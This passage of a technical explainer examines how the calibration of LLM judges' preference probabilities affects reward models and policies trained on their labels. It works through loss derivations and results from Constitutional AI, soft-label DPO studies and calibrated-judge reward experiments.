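If the averages are m_A = 0.6 and m_B = 0.2, A gets a probability of 0.75. If the label favours A, the loss is −log 0.75, so the method trains the probability with a logarithmic score. Training raises m_A and lowers m_B. It also makes traces more likely when they lead to a high probability of "Yes" for the preferred response.

The gradient also multiplies each update by the probability the model gave to the response people rejected, which is 0.25 here. If the model had favoured B by the same margin, it would be 0.75, so training concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong.

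This multiplier also makes the preference probability settle at p*. Suppose 70% of labels favour A and the model gives A a probability of p. The upward and downward updates balance when 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × p, which gives p = 0.7. Without the multiplier, the updates for A would always outweigh those for B, and training would keep pushing p towards 1. When Feng and colleagues removed the multiplier when training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics.

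Their results otherwise favour the method. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method was right on 70.4% of the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, compared with 64.7% for a pairwise judge trained with GRPO to name the preferred response. On mathematics pairs, the method was right on 85.4% and the GRPO judge on 53.7%. The labels included human preferences and, for the mathematics pairs, known answers. The test pairs came from the same three kinds of task as the training pairs.

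The objective should encourage calibrated preference probabilities, but Feng and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiments don't show that it produced them. They also tested the model with a single greedy trace for each response, so the results don't evaluate the average over traces used in training.

### Probabilities over a scale of scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) omits the reasoning trace. Its model, OPRM, reads one response and gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9, using the model's probabilities for those nine digits. The probability that A beats B is then the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

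P(A over B) = Σ P(A scores s) × P(B scores below s)

If A has a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 5, while B always scores 6, then A wins with probability 0.6. Training maximises the log of the probability that the response labelled as better wins. The win probabilities of A and B can add to less than 1 because the scores can tie.

A second version also uses labels that describe each response as bad, normal or good, and training moves the probability towards scores of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9 respectively. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this version had an ECE of 5.18% on RewardBench, compared with 10.62% for OPRM without the quality labels and 26.72% for the original model.

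These figures concern the three quality levels, not preferences between two responses. A model could correctly identify two responses as good but badly misjudge how many people prefer one of them. GPT-4o and people had verified the reference labels, which were not the votes of a population. RewardBench is also a weak test of unfamiliar data because its test material may have appeared in training data. The researchers exclude it from one of their overall averages because of this known contamination.

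### When all the samples agree

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a technical report from the company Gnani.AI, describes a judge that compares two responses. It reasons about both, gives each a helpfulness score, and then has to rank one above the other. The developers trained it on preferences in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam.

If the reward depends only on the verdict, GRPO gets no training signal from a pair when all the judge's samples choose the same side, because they all earn the same reward. Adding a calibration term can keep such groups useful. Suppose every sample prefers A but the stated probabilities range from 0.6 to 0.95. The Brier reward is then higher for the higher probabilities if the label is A, and for the lower ones if it is B. The developers met the same problem when they later trained a policy partly on pass-or-fail checks. They had to discard 35% to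 49% of the groups scored by those checks because the answers had all passed or all failed.

The developers describe the judge's helpfulness scores as calibrated, but their main evidence is accuracy. The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. It scored 88.3% on JudgeBench, but only 83.7% when the developers limited its answers to 4,096 tokens, because some were cut off before the verdict. Another model chose the preferred response in each of the roughly 98,000 training pairs, and the developers acknowledge that they did not validate the judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

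## What happens when the judge's labels train a reward model or a policy?

Developers often use a judge to label preference pairs and then train a scalar reward model on those labels. If the judge's preference probabilities are overconfident, the reward model learns too large a gap between the two responses' scores. In a simple case, we can calculate this error exactly.

### What a label teaches a scalar reward model

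Let t be the label for a pair, given as the probability that A is better, and let d = r_A − r_B be the margin between the two scores. The training loss is the cross-entropy

loss = −t × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − t) × log(1 − sigmoid(d))

When t = 1, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Its slope with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − t, so training raises the margin while the predicted probability is below the label and lowers it while the prediction is above the label. The loss is lowest when the two are equal:

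r_A − r_B = logit(t) = log(t / (1 − t))

Suppose 70% of people prefer A. Training on a label of 0.7 pushes the margin toward 0.85. If an overconfident judge supplies a label of 0.95 instead, the target margin is 2.94. If the label is always 1, no finite margin is large enough, as Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*.

These figures come from a derivation, not an experiment. They assume that the reward model has plenty of data, can learn a separate margin for each kind of pair, and trains until the loss stops falling. In practice developers stop training earlier, so a constant label of 1 produces a large margin rather than an infinite one.

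Errors can also add up across pairs, because a scalar reward model gives each response a single score. If A leads B by 0.85 and B leads C by 0.85, each a probability of 0.70, then A leads C by 1.69, a probability of 0.84. With labels of 0.95 on the first two pairs, A would lead C by 5.89, a probability of 0.997.

### One verdict per pair, or a majority of nine

A reward model can learn a moderate margin from hard labels. Suppose the training data contain many pairs like the two birthday messages, each with a warm message and a joke. On every pair, 70% of people prefer the warm message, and the judge chooses it with probability q = 0.7. If the developer samples one verdict per pair, a reward model that treats the pairs alike learns the right margin, logit(0.7) ≈ 0.85, just as a judge can learn a 70% share from single labels.

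If the developer samples nine verdicts per pair and keeps only the majority, the warm message wins about 90% of these votes, so the reward model learns a margin of 2.21. It then predicts that 90% of people prefer the warm message, and the Brier score of this prediction is no better than that of predicting 0.5. The labels have still improved by one measure, because the share that match the more popular message has risen from 70% to 90%.

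The table compares several ways of labelling these pairs:

| Label | Average label for the warm message | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled verdict | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Share of nine votes | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| One verdict, kept only if a second sample agrees | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| Majority of nine votes | 0.90 | 2.21 |
| Overconfident stated probability | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| The judge's likelier verdict every time | 1 | No limit |

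The third row shows that filtering also inflates the margin. Two independent samples both favour the warm message with probability 0.49 and both favour the joke with probability 0.09. The odds among the remaining pairs are therefore 49 to 9, the square of the original 7 to 3, so the margin doubles.

A developer who already has nine votes can avoid this by using the vote share as the label. The vote share has the same average as a single verdict but varies less, so the reward model needs fewer pairs to learn the margin. A judge trained with the Brier reward, like those of Li and colleagues, also produces a probability that can serve directly as t.

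Majority voting is more useful when one response is objectively right. If the judge multiplies 17 by 24 correctly in 70% of its traces, taking the majority of nine votes raises the share of correct labels to 90%. The larger margin is then an improvement, since the correct answer should always win.

Errors in q carry over to the reward model's margin. If people are evenly split but the judge chooses the warm message 95% of the time, training on single verdicts gives the reward model a margin of 2.94 instead of 0. If the reward model memorises individual pairs, each hard label pushes its pair towards an extreme margin.

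### From the reward model to the policy

During reinforcement learning, developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy satisfies

new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

If β is 0.5, a margin of 0.85 multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 5.4 compared with the starting model. The factor is 83 with the majority labels and 361 with the stated probability of 0.95.

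A developer can undo some of this by raising β, because doubling both β and every margin leaves the best policy unchanged. Majority voting multiplies every margin by a fairly similar amount. With nine votes, the multiplier is 2.5 when q = 0.6, 2.6 when q = 0.7 and 3.2 when q = 0.9. Developers who choose β by checking the policy's answers may therefore remove most of the distortion without measuring calibration.

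Changing β can't fix errors that affect some pairs more than others. Suppose a reward model learns helpfulness from single human votes and harmlessness from a judge's majority verdicts, and that 70% of people find response A more helpful while 70% find B less harmful. If the model adds the two effects, they should cancel, but A gains 0.85 for helpfulness and B gains 2.21 for harmlessness, so the model scores B well above A.

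### Soft, hard and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

In an early large experiment of this kind, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model at Anthropic on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. For each AI comparison, they gave a language model two responses and one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the response that a wise and ethical person would give. They then used the reward model to train a policy.

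In the first version, the judge answered without reasoning, and Bai and colleagues used its normalised probabilities of A and B as soft labels. These gave much better results than hard labels of 0 and 1. The researchers suspect this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, and the probabilities looked reasonably calibrated on their own test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

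In the second version, the judge reasoned first, so its probabilities were almost always near 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore clamped them, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Clamping them to between 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60% improved the results further. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

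Clamping the judge's probabilities to 40–60% limits the learned margin to logit(0.6), or 0.41, but does not recover which pairs are uncertain. A probability of 0.99 becomes 0.6 whether the judge has found dangerous instructions in one response or merely chosen between two reasonable tones. If different traces lead to different verdicts, the reward model can still learn a smaller margin by averaging over similar pairs, but clamping distorts that average too. When 70% of traces favour A, labels of 0.6 and 0.4 average 0.54, which gives a margin of only 0.16. Bai and colleagues note that extracting real soft labels would have required several reasoning traces per pair.

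The clamped labels helped even though they can't have been well calibrated. When one response gives instructions for a crime and the other refuses, far more than 60% of people would probably call the refusal less harmful. Clamping may have helped because it kept the AI labels from outweighing the human ones, or because smaller margins kept the policy closer to its starting point. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also calls the gains from these strategies qualitative and gives no scores for the different kinds of label.

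### Later tests of soft labels

Kim and colleagues tested soft labels that differ from pair to pair. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts in which GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10. They turned the difference between two ratings into a label:

t = sigmoid(γ × difference in ratings)

The constant γ sets how strongly a difference affects the label. A two-point lead becomes a label of 0.73 if γ is 0.5 and 0.88 if γ is 1.

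They mostly trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats β × log(π / π_start) as a response's reward, where π is its probability under the policy and π_start its probability under the starting model. The loss has the same form as a reward model's, so the derivation above still applies. The results below are for Google's Gemma 7B on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10:

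| Training labels from UltraFeedback | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Hard labels, all pairs | 7.40 |
| Soft label for each pair | 7.53 |
| Same label of 0.9 for every preferred response | 7.12 |
| Hard labels, without tied ratings (94% of pairs) | 6.93 |
| Hard labels, rating differences above 2 (35% of pairs) | 7.07 |

Soft labels did best, but they beat hard labels by only 0.13 points. Removing the tied pairs, whose hard labels were arbitrary, unexpectedly lowered the score by 0.47 points. Differences of this size may partly reflect variation between training runs. Soft labels had a larger advantage on a dataset of Reddit votes, where they raised the starting model's score from 6.84 to 7.23, while hard labels lowered it to 6.49.

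The uniform label of 0.9 resembles clamping because it limits the margin without showing which pairs are close. It did worse than hard labels here, so clamping may not work in other settings as it did in Constitutional AI.

The margins of the policy trained on hard labels also grew, as the derivation predicts. During the third pass through the data, they rose sharply on validation pairs and the policy's MT-Bench score fell. The margins of the policy trained on soft labels stayed moderate, and its implied preference probabilities had a much lower ECE on the part of RewardBench drawn from older preference datasets.

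Kim and colleagues then trained separate reward models and used them to pick the best of n answers. The quality of the chosen answers kept improving with soft labels, but with hard labels it peaked at n = 64, and for the 2B model it fell slightly by n = 256. This matters because a larger n gives more chances to pick an answer that the reward model overrates. On RewardBench, soft labels raised the 7B reward model's average accuracy from 73.3% to 74.6%, although its accuracy on reasoning fell from 70.2% to 64.1%.

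These experiments don't show that calibrated labels are best. Kim and colleagues chose γ to maximise validation accuracy and did not compare GPT-4's implied probabilities with people's preferences. GPT-4 also scored the policies on MT-Bench, so its preferences influenced both the training and the test.

### Better predictions, worse answers

Soft labels can make a policy better at predicting preferences but worse at writing. In an experiment in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), Google's PaLM 2-L judged pairs of responses without reasoning. Each soft label was the judge's verdict-token probability, averaged over both orders of the responses. The hard labels came from the same probabilities, so each pair had the same winner under both kinds of label.

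They compared DPO on hard labels with DPO on soft targets. They also tested their own method, geometric averaging, which multiplies the margin inside the loss by 2t − 1. This makes a pair count less as its label gets closer to 0.5. The table gives the share of comparisons in which PaLM 2-L preferred each policy's answer to its own reference answer:

| Test set | Hard labels | Soft targets | Geometric averaging |
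|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans for everyday tasks | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

Soft targets did worse than hard labels on three of the four sets. The gap was much larger when the reference plans came from GPT-4, with 35.7% for soft targets and 66.2% for hard labels. Yet the policy trained on soft targets was the most accurate on average at predicting the judge's preferences. The policy trained on hard labels was right on 94.0% of familiar kinds of pairs, but on only 61.6% of pairs that included GPT-4 plans and 66.3% of those that included GPT-3.5 plans.

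The paper attributes this to a mismatch between training, where soft targets train a policy to match a distribution of preferences, and evaluation, which considers only the policy's most probable answer. The choice of β may also contribute. Soft targets produce smaller margins, so at the same β the policy stays closer to its starting model. A smaller β would let it move further, and win rates at a single β don't measure how much of the gap would then remain.

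Kim and colleagues used the same soft-target loss as this experiment but found that it worked better than hard labels. Their labels came from differences in ratings, with a scale tuned for accuracy, while PaLM 2-L's labels came directly from its token probabilities. The models and tests also differed. A developer therefore can't assume that soft labels will improve DPO, even if they improve a reward model's predictions.

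For many pairs, a soft label is almost the same as a hard one. On common preference datasets, PaLM 2-L's probabilities for the preferred response were concentrated between 0.95 and 1, and the researchers had to construct more closely matched pairs to get more varied labels. The high probabilities could mean that the original pairs were easy or that the judge was overconfident, and the experiment does not distinguish the two.

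### Filtering and weighting by confidence

Some developers use confidence only to decide which pairs to keep. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge labelled 382 pairs twice, and only the 307 with consistent verdicts were kept, with hard labels, for DPO. After training on 89 of these pairs, a small policy won 18 of 24 comparisons on new prompts, lost 2 and tied 4. There was no run on unfiltered pairs, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed.

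Filtering requires only a good ranking of the verdicts. With a fixed cut-off such as 0.9, however, the share of wrong labels that get through can vary between kinds of task unless a score of 0.9 corresponds to the same accuracy in each.

Weighting is more sensitive to calibration. Geometric averaging multiplies a pair's margin by 2t − 1, which is 0.4 when t = 0.7 and 0.9 when t = 0.95. At the start of training, when the policy's margins are zero, a judge that reports 0.95 instead of 0.7 gives the pair 2.25 times as much weight. Geometric averaging keeps increasing the margin after the predicted probability reaches the label, so a less confident label slows the margin's growth but doesn't limit it.

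More elaborate weights may add little. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) used six preference datasets to test weights based on signals of reliability, such as an annotator's English proficiency and agreement between judges. Weighting the comparisons changed the average log loss by no more than 0.0002 on four of the datasets and made the results worse on the other two. The study was about estimating preferences from noisy judgments, and it did not weight pairs by a judge's calibrated probability or train a policy on them.

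### When only the winner matters

If a developer converts every probability into a hard label, 0.55 and 0.99 both become 1, so a correction changes the training data only if it changes the winner. Calibration doesn't matter in this case, or when a judge only picks the better of two candidate answers, though accuracy and order effects still do.

Calibration matters somewhat more when verdicts become a numerical reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a policy with GRPO, where each answer's reward is its average win rate against the other answers in its group. The reward is computed only from verdicts, but it depends on how consistently the judge repeats them.

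Suppose a judge compares three nearly equal answers. It prefers the first to each of the others, and the second to the third, each with probability 0.51. If it always returns its more likely verdict, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. If it returns sampled verdicts, the expected rewards are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so the differences are fifty times smaller. Individual samples would be noisy, but the noise would average out over training.

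Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would make these two sets of expected rewards equivalent. This removes the effect of an overconfident scale, but also the information that the three answers were almost equally good. Without that division, the size of a reward difference affects how much the policy learns from each prompt. Rewards then have to be on the same scale across prompts, or the policy will learn most from the prompts on which the judge is most overconfident.

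### A calibrated judge as the reward

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this kind of training with a judge from their own company, FuturixAI. In this judge, a 27B Qwen model reads a mathematics problem and one answer, and a trained layer converts the model's hidden state into probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" without generating text. Agnihotri and Kapoor averaged the probabilities over both orders of the options and corrected them with a Platt curve fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models.

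They used the corrected probability as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. It practised on 5,584 problems for 100 steps of GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation. The other runs used the same settings but different rewards. One used the verdict-token probability of the same 27B model, with the same prompt, averaging and correction procedure. Another used the answer key, and a third tossed a coin. These are the results on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems:

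| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 72.2% |
| Coin toss | 72.8% |
| Verdict-token probability | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked about as well as training with the answer key, though the judge had no access to the correct answers. Training with the coin toss gave almost no improvement, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the gain.

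The researchers also measured calibration on the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during each run. This is a harder test than a fixed benchmark because the answers change as the policy learns. The calibrated judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the verdict-token probability. Both were underconfident on average.

The calibrated judge's lead of 1.3 points over the verdict-token reward could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore make no claim about which reward trains a better policy. The difference was small partly because in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so neither reward could favor right answers over wrong ones in those groups.

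Even a clear lead would not have shown that calibration caused it, because the trained layer also ranked answers better. In groups with one correct answer, it gave that answer the highest reward 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the verdict token. A direct test would train one policy on a judge's raw probabilities and another on the same judge's corrected ones, but none of the runs used the raw probabilities.

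### Where the calibration failed

In a second experiment, the policy trained only on the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge became overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct.

The correction curve probably explains much of this error. About 36% of the answers used to fit it were correct, more than twice the share on the harder problems. If the judge's scores for right and wrong answers were distributed as they were in the fitting data, a corrected probability of 0.5 should be lowered to 0.27 on the harder problems. The same effect could explain why the judge's probabilities were too low on the full set of problems, where the policy was right much more often.

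After 50 steps on the hard problems, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH500 when trained with the judge's reward and 75.3% with the answer key. This difference could also be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, which narrowed the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key would have given 1 and 0. But the reward in this experiment included partial credit for the steps before the first error, which probably accounts for much of the 0.41.

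Calibration also varied by subject. Among answers that the uncorrected judge rated above 0.9, 87% were correct in mathematics but only 74% in coding. A developer who kept every answer above 0.9 would get twice the error rate in coding as in mathematics. Fitting the curve to 100 coding answers reduced the ECE in coding from 0.142 to 0.090. For the verdict-token judge, the curve fitted to mathematics worsened calibration in all four other subjects tested.

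The evidence comes from a company testing its own model, with one training run per reward and one small policy. The judge rated single answers that a program could check, so the experiment doesn't show how calibrated preference probabilities would affect training. On RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which measure preferences between responses, a scalar reward model had better Brier scores than FuturixAI's judge when both had the same number of calibration labels.

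### What developers of large models report

Developers of some of the largest open models now use generative judges in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing scalar reward models with a generative one for tasks that a program can't easily check. The policy itself serves as the judge and evaluates answers against written rubrics. Training improves its judging and its answers together. The report calls the resulting scores highly robust, but its description of the judge includes no calibration figures.

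*Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, combines rewards from automatic checks with a rubric-based reward in which the model evaluates its own outputs. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the rubric-based reward relies on pairwise comparisons, and the judge in the later Kimi K3 writes a rubric and ranks candidates in a tournament of such comparisons. They write that none of the three technical reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and that the Kimi K2 report lists finer handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

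Kimi K3's developers may have little need for calibrated probabilities at the tournament stage, because a tournament uses only the winners of its comparisons. Calibration matters more when a judge's reward is added to one from an automatic check, because the relative scale of the two rewards determines which influences the policy more.

When the policy is also the judge, its calibration can change with every update, so a measurement made before training soon goes out of date. Agnihotri and Kapoor could check their judge throughout training because every math problem had an answer key. Most of the tasks for which DeepSeek uses a generative judge have no answer key, so to check calibration on them, developers would have to collect new human votes on the policy's answers during training.
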